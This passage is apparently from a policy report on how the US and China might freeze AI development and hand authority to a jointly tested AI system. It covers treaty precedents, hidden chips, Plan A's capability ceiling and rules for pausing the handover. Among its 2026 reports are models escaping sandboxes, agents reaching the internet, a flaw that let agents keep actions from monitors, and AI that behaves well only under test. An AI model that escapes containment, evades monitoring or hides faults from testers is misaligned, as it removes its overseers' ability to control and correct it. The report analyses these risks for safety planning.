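The treaties that Finke surveys give this worry some support. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, expired in 1936 after Japan gave notice. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had no end date, but the United States left it in 2002. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted much better, and only North Korea has withdrawn. Nobody has left the Biological Weapons Convention, but Boris Yeltsin, as Russian president, admitted that his country had violated it.

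This record should worry anybody planning a halt of several decades. It is much weaker evidence against a two-year freeze, since all of these treaties lasted more than a decade.

Hidden chips also become more useful as a halt continues. Suppose a secret site has 1% of the computing power that trained the best lawful model. If better algorithms cut the computation needed threefold each year, the site could train an equally good model in the same training time after about 4.2 years, or after 2.6 years if the cut were sixfold. The secret project would then take the lead under a complete halt, but would still be behind if lawful systems had kept improving under supervision. An effective research ban would weaken this argument, since the secret project would have to discover all the better algorithms itself.

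An agreement between the two powers also can't freeze AI development in the rest of the world. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. So a short handover might finish before a third country caught up, but a long one would have to include other countries.

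A halt also delays better medicines and faster growth, which Scher and colleagues count among the drawbacks of their own plan. They reduce the delay by allowing current models and research on specific applications, but anything that depends on more capable general systems has to wait. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group were "not exactly de-growthers" and wanted to avoid the risks so that they could enjoy the growth.

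The two plans differ less than their names suggest. Plan A also includes a pause, and the planners think that in the best versions of Plan S, participants would expect to resume development after several years. The planners' choice between them depends on how long the deal would hold and whether somewhat more capable AI would help with safety. That choice matters less for a handover that needs its strictest limits for only a year or two than for a plan covering decades.

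### How a freeze should end

None of the treaties in Finke's survey specifies how the parties would know that the treaty had achieved its purpose. They mostly deal with a country that wants to leave early. He thinks an AI agreement needs a *relaxation condition*, which defines when the parties may raise the limit. Above all, it should reflect whether the danger has really fallen. It should also leave each state a way out, be easy to verify and, if possible, have worked in an earlier treaty.

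A fixed end date for the treaty's limits is easy to verify but isn't tied to safety, and companies that expect the limits to end will spend the last months preparing to race. If the limits end after a long enough period without AI accidents, anyone who wants to keep them can cause an accident. Progress in safety research would be the most accurate condition for ending the limits, but it is hard to define.

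Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours in total trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed all ten within five days. A treaty that relaxed its limits based on the first result would have done so too soon.

He recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If the parties could not agree on its proposals, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This is sensible given how little is known, but it works poorly with a plain compute cap, which would have lost much of its effect by then.

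A freeze could end when the joint system took over. This is easier to recognise than adequate safety, and Finke considers a similar condition for relaxing limits, the creation of a global AI project. But a state that gained from the freeze could prolong it by refusing to take part, which is the veto discussed earlier. An end date would limit the delay. To avoid rewarding a side that simply waited for the date, the parties could raise the limits in small steps instead of removing them all at once. Finke expects an AI treaty to loosen this way in any case.

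The rules for leaving the agreement early matter as much. Finke suggests four months' notice. He imagined a country outside the agreement starting to build a data centre big enough to catch up, and the quickest such project so far took about four months. Scher and colleagues ask for twelve months, during which the departing country would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

Four months' notice is short for a handover. It is one doubling time on the steady growth path, and the remaining party would have to decide within it whether to resume training, with part of its computing power already in the joint system. Twelve months would be safer on paper, but a great power that had decided to leave would be unlikely to ship its chips abroad first, and North Korea continued its weapons programme despite sanctions after it left the nuclear treaty. The notice period would therefore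 have to be physically enforced. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let each power permanently shut down the other's clusters, but leave them out of their draft.

### Would either government agree?

Many specialists think binding limits are out of reach. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, writes that agreements with real force are "probably not possible right now". He recommends what he calls AI safety in parallel, in which each country would make its own AI safer for its own security, whatever the other did, and the two would share information about threats and how to test for dangerous abilities.

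Sharing tests can also help a rival build better AI, so he proposes weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, the United States should probably want even an adversary to have it. Neither side would need to trust the other's promises. In a long technical conversation, American officials could tell whether their Chinese counterparts had thought seriously about a risk, which would be some evidence of what China might do.

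Sheehan's reading of the politics is hard to dispute. Scher and colleagues also say that nobody has the political will for their agreement today, and their early steps of talking and exchanging information resemble his programme. But his objection applies to the handover itself as well as to a freeze. A government that refuses to stop training for a year will not give its chips to a joint system either, so if he is right about the coming years, no handover will happen.

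Parallel safety work can't replace a freeze once a handover is under way, because it leaves both countries free to train whatever they like. A safer national system can still become more capable than the joint one. One proponent of parallel safety work admits that it may prove insufficient, and treats binding agreements as a bonus. Parallel safety work would help most with preparation, since two governments that had spent several years comparing tests would find it much easier to agree on whether a joint system had passed.

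One part of his advice conflicts with what a handover would require. He wants the United States to refuse if China offers safety measures in exchange for looser controls on chip exports, since half-hearted safety work achieves little. But every stage of a handover involves bargaining, and the side losing ground may need chips as compensation. The two governments could keep technical talks separate from the bargaining for a while, but not once test results determine who transfers what.

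### What to freeze at each stage

The table applies these arguments to the five-stage handover described at the start. It is this report's own proposal and is not taken from any published plan.

| Stage | National training | Algorithm research | Chips | Existing systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Declare computing power | Announce large runs | No limit | No undeclared sites | No limit |
| 2. Install verification | Cap | No work on evading the checks | New chips only at monitored sites | No limit |
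| 3. Build the joint system | Cap, with the joint system exempt | General-purpose work moves to the joint project | New chips only at monitored sites | Monitor use for AI research |
| 4. Test it | Stop | Stop, if the last two stages exceed nine months | No increase | No use for AI research |
| 5. Transfer authority | Stop | Stop, if the last two stages exceed nine months | National totals fall | No use for AI research |

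The first stage can't include a real freeze, because neither side yet knows where the other's chips are. If one government promised to stop training, the other would have no good way to check. Each government could at least announce its large training runs, and the other could compare the announcements with what it sees at the biggest data centres.

During the second and third stages, a cap is enough if the parties retest as capability grows. The one kind of research they need to restrict from the beginning is work on evading the inspectors, such as by training across scattered sites. A single success could make the new equipment useless before engineers finish installing it. The number of chips matters because, as Gan notes, a country that keeps adding chips during a freeze can break out of it faster each month. New chips do less harm at monitored sites, where the other side can count them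 and see roughly how they are used.

Moving researchers into the joint project in the third stage may work better than banning their research. Scher and colleagues describe a precedent, the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. A joint project would need many of the people inspectors most wanted to watch, and paying them well would give them less reason to work in secret. Working together would also spread each country's best methods to the other, which the leading side would dislike.

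National training must stop completely in the last two stages, because the parties are then relying on test results and on a joint system that may already be behind. How much else they must freeze depends on how quickly they finish. If the test takes four months and the transfer slightly less, the last two stages take about eight months. In that time, unrestricted research would improve algorithms enough to multiply the value of a fixed amount of computation by about 2.1 at the threefold rate or 3.3 at the sixfold rate, both within the fourfold limit. If each stage took eight months, the factor would be 4.3 or 10.9, so the parties would need to restrict research as well.

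The ban on using existing systems for AI research applies in either case, since those systems could make progress faster than both estimates. It would be the hardest rule in the table to enforce. Inspectors could begin with the few companies that build the leading models, because they have the staff, data and unreleased systems to make the best use of automated research. A hospital or bank that rents one of these models would need little inspection.

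## Could both sides raise a shared capability ceiling instead?

Two rivals could let their AI systems improve in step under a shared ceiling instead of freezing them. Such a deal might outlast a complete halt, because both sides would keep gaining from it. But they would have to stop raising the ceiling before they gave AI any authority, and also limit new chips. Otherwise, if the deal collapsed, both could race much faster than before.

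*AI 2040: Plan A* contains the most detailed published schedule for raising such a ceiling. The AI Futures Project released it in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, according to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Plan A keeps many national and company AI systems and never builds one joint successor, so it is not a negotiated handover in the sense used so far. It is still relevant to how fast a handover should go, because it requires two rivals to keep AI growing at an agreed rate for years and then transfer some authority to it.

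### The schedule

The table combines the summary by Astral Codex Ten with the starting date in thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029–2030 | The two countries make a deal, and training stops while they set up inspections |
| Early 2030s | Companies train new models under a ceiling that both countries raise together |
| Mid-2030s | The ceiling stops at the level of the best human experts |
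| About 2040 | Governments give AI the final say over a few matters, such as nuclear weapons |
| Soon afterwards | AI systems develop superintelligence |

During the first halt, the two countries would move nearly all chips into licensed data centres that the other side could audit. Under the rules listed in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip factories, their customers and the data centres would register with their government and accept inspections, and anyone reselling chips would need further permission. The chips would eventually carry cryptographic software that would let either country stop them at any time. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the initial monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment would add 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. These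 costs are small compared with what companies already spend on data centres.

The rules also have political drawbacks. Ramez Naam calls them "profoundly authoritarian" despite good intentions. thezvi replies that Naam is comparing the plan with a world in which AI advances at full speed and nothing goes seriously wrong.

Once training resumed, existing companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek would keep building and selling models, which people everywhere could use. No model could exceed the current capability ceiling. Under a rule the planners call *total research transparency*, companies would have to publish how they design and train their models, but they could keep their weights (the numbers that make up a finished model) and their customers' conversations private.

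In the mid-2030s the ceiling would stop rising. By then AI could do most white-collar work, and in the scenario only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036. Safety would depend mainly on *control*, meaning preventing AI from doing damage even if it is misaligned. The systems would run in sealed data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, while AI from other companies and countries watched for suspicious behaviour. Vast numbers of these expert-level systems would research how to make more capable AI safe.

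The transfer around 2040 would cover what Astral Codex Ten calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. An AI would control the nuclear missiles and could refuse to launch them for somebody attempting a coup, but presidents and party leaders would still make ordinary policy. Each country could give its AI its own values or leave the choice to companies and individuals, and the AIs would settle conflicts by bargaining.

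In Wei Dai's terms, this is a trade rather than a merger. The two governments don't have to design a system together, but each still has to trust the other's. Beijing would need to believe that the AI guarding American missiles would refuse an improper order, even though Americans had trained it. Published research would help Chinese experts judge this, but the system might still behave well only during tests. They would face the same problem with every foreign system that held a share of authority.

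### How fast could the ceiling rise?

A ceiling lets the parties choose a doubling time rather than accept whatever the technology produces, which is its main attraction for anyone planning a handover. Plan A makes only partial use of this. In its scenario, the world's stock of computing power grows by a factor of about 5 a year from 2030 to 2033, and by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year from 2034. These figures come from a supplement to the scenario, quoted in Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought, *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*.

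If capability grew as fast as computing power, an 18-month stage in the early 2030s would bring elevenfold growth, well over the fourfold limit used in the earlier examples. A stage of the same length after 2034 would bring 1.4- to 2.8-fold growth. Better algorithms would raise both figures. So even under an agreed ceiling, approvals can go out of date quickly, and two governments in the middle of a handover would probably want the slower rate from the start.

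A model's abilities are hard to predict before training, so inspectors would probably have to approve each large run based on its size and method, test the finished model, and order the company to shut it down if it exceeded the ceiling. By then, someone might have copied the model. The parties could reduce this risk by raising the ceiling in small steps and approving only runs they expected to finish well below it.

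An equal ceiling addresses the commitment problem in model quality, since neither side's models fall behind, but shares of computing power can still shift. Before the deal, the United States has 80% of the world's computing power and China has 8%. By 2040, the scenario gives them 35% and 20%. If the odds of winning a race simply followed these shares, America's chance against China would fall from 91% to 64%, or about 2.7 percentage points a year. In the earlier bargaining model, with a 5% discount rate, a party that starts with a 91% chance and thinks a race would destroy a fifth of the benefits does better by leaving the deal if it loses more than 1.7 points a year. If it thinks a race would destroy half, the limit is 5.5 points, so the United States should stay.

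The follower might refuse for the opposite reason. thezvi reports an argument that China would accept equality in AI but not a deal that preserved American superiority. He thinks common ground would be hard to find, though peace agreements have often looked impossible before they were signed.

Growth outside AI research could also upset the balance. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the ratio of American to Chinese output would increase about ninefold in ten years. Under Plan A, countries would therefore use tradable permits for computing power to limit growth to one doubling a year, and would confine the fastest AI-driven industry to zones that everyone monitors. A two-year handover might not need these limits, because the same difference in growth rates would increase the ratio by a factor of only about 1.6.

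### Why the planners prefer more chips to better algorithms

The ceiling could rise because companies use more chips or find better algorithms. The planners chose chips because a government can count them, locate them and destroy them if the deal fails, whereas researchers can't unlearn an algorithm. Leaked algorithms also help secret projects, which gain nothing from a lawful data centre in another country.

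Davidson adds a safety reason that he accepts himself. A developer with plenty of chips can run very large models that reason in readable text, while one with few chips has more incentive to use *neuralese*, in which a model passes strings of numbers from one reasoning step to the next. Neuralese can be more efficient, but people cannot read it.

The planners expect that making companies publish their research on algorithms would slow it, because companies would invest less in ideas that competitors could copy at once. Regulators would also see what everyone was doing and could ban dangerous methods. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project announcement, one participant reports that Dean has since accepted that most of the slowing must come from regulation, not publication. Openness might even attract more researchers, since they often like to publish.

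Another participant doubts that the regulators could manage it. He imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a method that makes its AI more pleasant to use. Academics suspect that the method also makes the AI smarter. The American regulator, with 200 staff and many other complaints, takes months to raise the matter, and by then several companies have copied the method. Tests later suggest that it makes models more deceptive, but the president is occupied with a war. The participant guesses that such rules would slow research on algorithms by a factor of two at most.

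Some critics want secrecy instead. One argues in the same discussion that AI advanced largely because researchers shared their ideas freely, including the transformer, and that restricting this exchange would slow progress more than anything else in the plan. The objection is that American and Chinese officials inside each other's laboratories would still learn of any dramatically efficient method. Both governments could then run it in secret, on too few chips for inspectors to notice.

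Openness has a clearer advantage for safety, because outsiders could check what values a company was giving its AI and whether it was cutting corners. According to thezvi, OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak praised this part of the plan for sharing information widely, whereas most safety proposals restrict it to laboratories and governments. In a handover, openness would also let each side examine the methods behind the other's systems well before the formal tests.

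### The hidden chips

The preference for chips depends heavily on an estimate of what a cheater could achieve. The planners think inspectors would miss about 1.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using those chips would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence.

In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, its secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, roughly half of them doing AI research, according to a reply from the planners in the AI Futures Project discussion. The secret project therefore has 0.25% of the world's chips, or about 3% of China's if China holds 8% of the world total. That is somewhat more than the 1.5% estimate would give it.

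One reader calculated that the secret project would reach superintelligence in about 2044, and asked why it would take more than ten years to do what an open race would do in one. The planners answered that progress depends strongly on computing power, and the project has about 1/200 as much as lawful researchers had at the start.

Under the previous section's estimates of algorithmic progress, a project could make up for a 200-fold shortage of chips in about 4.8 years if algorithms improved threefold a year, or in roughly three years if they improved sixfold. It would take a decade if the algorithms available to the project improved only about 1.7-fold a year.

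The other check uses the planners' own rule that ten times the computing power makes research about five times as fast during a runaway acceleration. Applied in reverse, the rule implies that a project with a two-hundredth of the chips would be about 40 times slower, so a year's work would take about 40 years. The planners' answer lies between the results of the two checks, so it is plausible but not at all precise.

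It also assumes that nobody finds a far cheaper way to build AI. In a reply under the LessWrong copy of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the estimate argues that such discoveries have been rare and that Plan A gives no special reason to expect more of them. That is fair, but a single discovery would be enough to break the assumption, and under total research transparency the cheats could read about it. Another danger, besides hidden chips, is that a government might conceal forbidden research in the apparently innocent traffic of an inspected data centre, as a participant in the AI Futures Project discussion warns.

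Some errors would favour the inspectors. AI chips may wear out after about five years, and a secret project could not easily replace them. The planners also expect good lie detectors and better inspections to expose any such project before 2040. Under every figure above, a secret project of this size would be too slow to catch up during a two-year handover, but under the faster estimates it could catch up over five years.

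### Dry tinder

More lawful data centres would keep the hidden project far behind, but they would also make it more dangerous if the deal collapsed. Davidson compares them to buildings of dry tinder put up by a city that has stopped a fire outside its gates, which would make the fire burn much faster if it got in.

He starts from the planners' rule. If C is the factor by which computing power has grown since the deal, then

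speed-up = 5^(log₁₀ C), or roughly C^0.7.

The table applies this to a burst of AI progress that would have taken a year in 2030. The 2035 row and the last column are additional calculations. In the last column, a tenth of the work is assumed to go no faster with more chips.

| Deal fails at the start of | Computing power | Speed-up | Time needed | Time needed if a tenth of the work stays slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
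| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2033 | about 100 | 25 | 2 weeks | 50 days |
| 2035 | about 1,000 | 125 | 3 days | 39 days |
| 2040 | about 10,000 | about 600 | under a day | 37 days |

The last column reflects an objection from a reader of the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. If an experiment takes a week to give a result, buying more chips won't speed it up. Another reader adds that current models think quickly but acquire deep new skills only through slow retraining. These objections make the one-day figure hard to believe, but they don't solve the plan's problem, because even a month is very little time for two governments to notice a secret race and agree on a response.

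The new data centres could also make a collapse more likely. Each side would know that the other might gain a decisive lead within weeks, so each would be tempted to go first. More countries and companies would have enough chips to try. A cheat could also immediately use the growing number of published algorithms that regulators had judged too dangerous to use.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous the alternative is. Davidson points out that if an ordinary race would almost certainly kill everyone, making it faster adds little danger. But if a chip shortage would have prevented runaway progress, and the risk was closer to 10%, building all those data centres could make a moderate danger severe.

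### Would anyone destroy the data centres?

The planners propose *mutually assured compute destruction*. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese forces, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted permission from the rival country. If either side cheated, the other could shut down or destroy the cheater's data centres, returning both sides to roughly where they were before the deal.

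A shared ceiling works only if violations are detected quickly. If inspectors took several days to notice a violation in 2040, the cheating side might already have much more capable AI. Even if it didn't, it could copy the weights and new algorithms to a safe place before it lost the data centres. It might also have secretly disabled the shutdown system or sent troops to defend the sites. A reader replying to Forethought argues that good enough verification would solve most of these problems. It would certainly help with detection, but inspectors cannot make a government act on what they find.

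The deal depends on each side being willing to strike the other's data centres, and Davidson's biggest worry is that they might not be. In nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because the other would retaliate, and the same logic would lead each side to leave the other's data centres alone. A strike would also have to include chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then might be most of the physical economy. Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls on its chips, and the pressure against destroying whole industries would be far greater.

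The threat would also be less believable from China than from the United States. Each country would keep a reserve of chips beyond its rival's reach, with ten American chips for every Chinese one, the same ratio as before the deal. Suppose the United States cheated in 2040, and each side's chance of winning again equalled its share of computing power. China would have a 36% chance in an open race but only 9% if both sides lost their new data centres. Even if destroying the data centres removed all risk of an AI takeover, China would gain from doing so only if it thought the race had more than a 75% chance of ending in a takeover. If America's head start had already halved China's chance of winning the race, that threshold would be 50%. If China cheated instead, the United States would raise its chance of winning from 64% to 91% by destroying both sides' new data centres.

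This crude calculation leaves out the economic losses, but it shows a difficult choice between unequal and equal reserves. The unequal reserves reassure the United States, because it would regain much of its lead if the deal failed. They also give China a reason not to carry out its threat. Equal reserves would make that threat more believable, but the United States would lose the lead it was trying to protect.

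Davidson suggests that, as the number of chips grows, highly reliable AI systems could automatically bomb the data centres if they detected a violation. That would remove the hesitation, but it would also give AI control of weapons years before the tests Plan A requires for that step.

### Restricting chips instead

Several critics would reverse the planners' choice by restricting chips and letting algorithms improve. One participant in the AI Futures Project discussion calls this Plan A* and thinks it might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Another would go further and dismantle the supply chain, destroying many existing chips, the leading factories and the machines that equip them. He estimates that a country that broke the deal would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild, which would be enough time to negotiate again.

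China's experience gives this some support. According to press reports quoted in the discussion, China has been trying since about 2019 to build its own lithography machine for printing the most advanced chips, and hopes to produce working chips with it by 2028. That would be nearly a decade of heavily state-funded work, although a country that had already built such machines could presumably rebuild them faster.

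The planners concede that dismantling the supply chain might be as good as their own plan or better. Their main worry is that a secret project with 100,000 hidden chips might take the lead if countries gave up their lawful data centres, though it could achieve little while those were running. The proposal's author replies that a government frightened enough to blow up its own chip factories would be unlikely to start such a project, and that anyone who did would need visible factories and robots to turn better AI into military power.

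Davidson leans towards a milder version, in which governments stop building data centres and slowly raise capability through better software. His best argument is that this choice is easier to reverse. If the software route proves too dangerous, the parties can build more data centres later, whereas reversing the chip route would mean persuading people to destroy enormously valuable hardware. But better software leaks to secret projects, and it may lead sooner to AI reasoning that humans can't read. Companies could reduce the leakage by favouring methods that work only on very large clusters or on specialised chips.

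The length of the agreement probably decides whether any rise in capability should come from chips or software. Over ten years, leaked algorithms could help a secret project a great deal, so the planners' preference for adding chips makes sense. Over two or three years, leaks have less time to matter, but if the handover failed, the planned rate of construction would leave 25 to 125 times as many chips as at the start. For a handover that short, it would be safer to hold the number of chips steady and, if the parties wanted capability to rise, raise it slowly through software.

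### Early or late?

Plan A contains two long waits, one while inspectors set up and a longer one after AI reaches the level of the best human experts, just before the handover of authority. Whether most of the delay should come that late depends on how useful AI would be to safety researchers and how long the deal would last.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a decade of safety research by humans alone probably wouldn't be enough. He thinks a few years might be enough with a billion honest AI researchers working at 100 times human speed. If he's right, a year of waiting would accomplish far more in 2036 than in 2030. The testers would also be examining systems close to those about to receive authority, so their results would be less likely to go out of date.

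But the plan depends on the AI researchers being honest and competent. Nate Soares of MIRI expects humans working with AI on this problem to agree on wrong answers and proceed anyway. If he is right, a long wait late in the schedule would make people more confident without making them safer. He still sees some hope in trying the plan, because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to stop completely.

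If governments postpone all their caution until a long pause late in the deal, the deal may also collapse before that pause begins. Suppose, purely as an example, that it had a 5% chance of collapsing each year. There would be a 23% chance that it collapsed in the first five years, before the pause had begun, and by then the number of chips would have grown about a thousandfold.

Some early delay is unavoidable because inspectors need time to install equipment, and ending the halt before then would mean trusting a ceiling that nobody could check. Kokotajlo thinks developers would have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence, not just once at a well-chosen point, and sometimes restart a training run with a different design, because a capable AI could hide its faults until it was too late to correct them. That favours regular stops as the ceiling rises, with the longest one at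 the end.

The transfer itself could also go more slowly. Richard Ngo, who criticised drafts of the plan, would prefer a slower handoff to AI than the scenario describes, and thezvi writes that he and the planners would too. According to Astral Codex Ten, the scenario has superintelligence follow so soon after the 2040 transfer mainly for the sake of the story. If trustworthy AI systems advised waiting until 2100, people should wait. After the transfer, AI would hold the nuclear weapons and could prevent the agreement from breaking down, so delay would be much less risky.

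This makes the wait before the first transfer more valuable than any wait after it. Once AI controls the weapons, people can safely take their time only if they were right to trust it. 80,000 Hours reports that the planners estimate roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if the world adopts Plan A, which Kokotajlo compares to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". They put the odds of adoption at 5–20%, which implies a 4–17% chance that the world both follows the plan and avoids catastrophe. If alignment remained unsolved, the planners would extend the pause for as long as necessary, which makes sense only while the deal can hold.

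The two powers could replace the fixed training cap with a slowly rising ceiling while they install verification and build a joint successor. They would still halt national training during the last two stages. They should also stop adding chips before testing begins, so that a collapse of the agreement would not release years of unused computing power. Any extra months would be best used immediately before the first chips move, when testers have the finished system and either government can still refuse it.

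## What if the joint system outgrows the design both sides approved?

The two powers should stop upgrading the joint system and transferring chips, then restore the last version they both approved. For later decisions, a rule written before the transfer began would serve them better than a new negotiation, because each side would now know what it could gain by delaying. If they want the extra capability, the safest way is to build and test a new version together. Letting the system design its own replacement might be faster, but it would rely on methods that barely exist.

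### Four tenths of the way

Suppose both governments have tested a joint system that completes 16-hour tasks half the time. They agree that it may grow fourfold, to 64-hour tasks, while they transfer authority to it. Any further growth must wait for a later stage with harder tests. Each country stops training its own models and moves a tenth of its chips every twelve days. After seven weeks, each has moved four tenths. Then a routine check finds that the joint system can complete 100-hour tasks half the time. Its engineers improved it without retraining, by finding a better way to divide long jobs among its copies.

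The system has not misbehaved, and it may not have passed the limit. If the measurement were as uncertain as METR's for Claude Opus 4.5, the plausible range would be roughly 55 to 230 hours. One government could then claim that the system was still within the limit, while the other claimed that it was at more than three times the limit.

If the two countries started with equal numbers of chips, the joint system now has 40% of the total and each country has 30%. Together the countries could still overpower it, but only if its AI were not much better than theirs. If strength were capability multiplied by chips, a 1.5-fold advantage in capability would make the joint system as strong as both countries combined, and it is now about six times as capable as the version they approved. This crude measure exaggerates the danger, because governments also control power supplies and armies. Even so,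 stopping at 40% is less safe than the share of chips alone would imply.

### Two kinds of pause

The parties can pause the system's capability and the transfer independently. Pausing capability means nobody retrains the system, gives it new tools or changes how its copies work together. Pausing the transfer means the system receives no more chips.

| What they pause | What they leave unsolved |
|---|---|
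| Capability only | A system that nobody has tested at its present level keeps gaining authority |
| Transfer only | The system keeps improving on the chips it already has |
| Both | The system is still above the limit and still controls four tenths of the chips |

A pause in capability growth is also incomplete if the transfer continues. With the next tenth of the chips, the joint system could run 25% more copies, which might raise its performance without any new training. If the parties pause only the transfer, the system keeps changing while the testers examine it. With a four-month doubling time, its capability would double during a four-month test.

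Pausing both the joint system and the national systems gives the testers something fixed to examine, but it leaves the untested version of the joint system in charge during testing. Restoring the approved version solves that problem. The approved version is a reasonable substitute because, with the national systems frozen, its rivals are no more capable than when it passed its tests, apart from any secret ones. However, the engineers would still know the technique that caused the jump in capability. The technique requires no model training, so either country could apply it to its own models within days, and the pause would have to forbid that too.

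The halt might also come when one side has transferred more than the other. If one had just transferred a fifth tenth of its original chips while its rival had transferred only four, it would have five tenths left against its rival's six. Under the earlier crude assumption that the odds of winning a conflict are proportional to the chips each side holds, its chance of winning would be about 45%. The parties should therefore make the transfers equal again before anything else, even if that means moving one more portion during the pause.

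The two sides can't pause indefinitely, because a secret project could keep improving its algorithms in the meantime. At the threefold or sixfold yearly rates discussed earlier, a four-month pause would let it get 1.4 to 1.8 times as much from each chip.

### The laboratory pauses of 2026

AI companies stopped work midway several times in 2026, which is some evidence that an agreed halt is practical.

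Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed test environment. The company paused again in September after one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The second pause covered both training and internal use of its most capable models, and ended on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

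During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, partly through previously unknown flaws in open-source software. OpenAI fixed the flaws it found and tightened its network restrictions before resuming.

Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic wrote in August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

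These companies were willing to stop at some commercial cost, but they gave up little compared with what a handover would require. With a four-month doubling time, an 11-day pause means losing about 6% of growth, while a four-month retest means losing a whole doubling. Each company also decided alone, without needing a competitor to agree that the danger was real or that the repairs had worked.

That agreement would be hard to get. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers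 had not verified the fixes. A rival government would probably want to inspect such repairs itself before it moved another tenth of its chips.

### Stop and approve again

The simplest response is to treat the 100-hour system as a new one, test it for four months and continue only if both governments sign again. This requires no special clause in the treaty, but the two sides must then bargain over a situation the treaty does not cover.

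Economists call an agreement with such gaps an *incomplete contract*. Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, point out that the parties may be unable to describe future events precisely enough for a court to verify later which one occurred. The dispute over whether the joint system is at 55 or 230 hours is an example. Both governments may understand what "too capable" was supposed to mean and still be unable to prove to an outsider that the system has reached that point.

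*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies the theory to the design of AI systems and collects other reasons for gaps. People can't think of everything, and detailed terms are costly to draft and enforce. The parties may also leave a question open deliberately, expecting to know more later. Or one of them may keep quiet about a risk because raising it would reveal something valuable. A country whose laboratory had already discovered how to divide long jobs among copies would have had a reason not to propose a clause about that technique.

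Waiting for better information creates a risk that economists call *hold-up*. Once a country has moved four tenths of its chips, its rival can refuse to approve the next step without some concession. The first contract largely determines who has this leverage, because it sets what each side gets if the talks fail.

Suppose finishing the handover is worth 100 in total, and the two countries split any gain from agreement equally. One has come to depend on the joint system for its hospitals and power grid, and the other has not.

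| What the treaty requires if talks fail | Dependent country gets without a deal | Other country gets without a deal | Division after a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the joint system | 20 | 40 | 40 and 60 |
| Keep the last approved version running | 35 | 40 | 47.5 and 52.5 |

In both cases the parties agree to continue, so the joint system is never shut down. But the shutdown clause still leaves the dependent country 7.5 worse off, so a government that expects to depend heavily on the system should negotiate hardest over that clause, even though it might never be used.

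Approving again can also become a formality. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss the distinction by economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between *formal authority*, the right to decide, and *real authority*, the capacity to make one's choice effective. Both governments still have the formal right to reject the new version. But if their testers can't follow what it does on a 100-hour job, they will depend on its own account of its work, and much of the real authority will already have passed to the system. The four months should therefore include tasks whose right answers the testers know independently, even if that makes the tests narrower.

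### A rule agreed in advance

The parties could avoid some of this bargaining by writing a rule before the first transfer. The rule might require an immediate halt and a return to the last approved version, allow four months for tests, and raise the limit if the system passes. Neither side would know yet which side would benefit from delay, so each would have reason to accept a fair procedure.

The two governments could still set the rule aside. Moore and Hart studied contracts with a mechanism for revising their terms, and found that the parties' ability to cancel the contract and write a new one severely limits the revisions the mechanism can produce.

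Suppose the rule requires the engineers to erase any joint system that exceeds its limit. Erasing it would leave each country with 30, while keeping it would give each 45. Both would then prefer to waive the rule, so nobody would insist on it. If keeping the system instead gave one country 60 and the other 25, the second country would insist on erasure unless it received at least 5 in compensation. The rule would then protect the second country's interests, through either erasure or compensation.

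This is a serious safety gap. An amendment rule can protect one government from the other, but it does little when both are too eager to continue. The parties would need a safeguard they could not quickly waive. They might require the consent of several other countries, or build a two-month waiting period into the chips' permits, so that even the two governments together could not make new permissions take effect sooner. The delay would not stop two determined governments, but it would give scientists and opponents in both countries time to object.

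The rule also has to specify how the parties communicate. In *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, the working paper behind the 1988 article, Hardman Moore and Hart (1985) found that the limits on revision depend crucially on this. In a handover, both sides might sign and date each test result as it arrived, so that neither could later deny having seen a warning.

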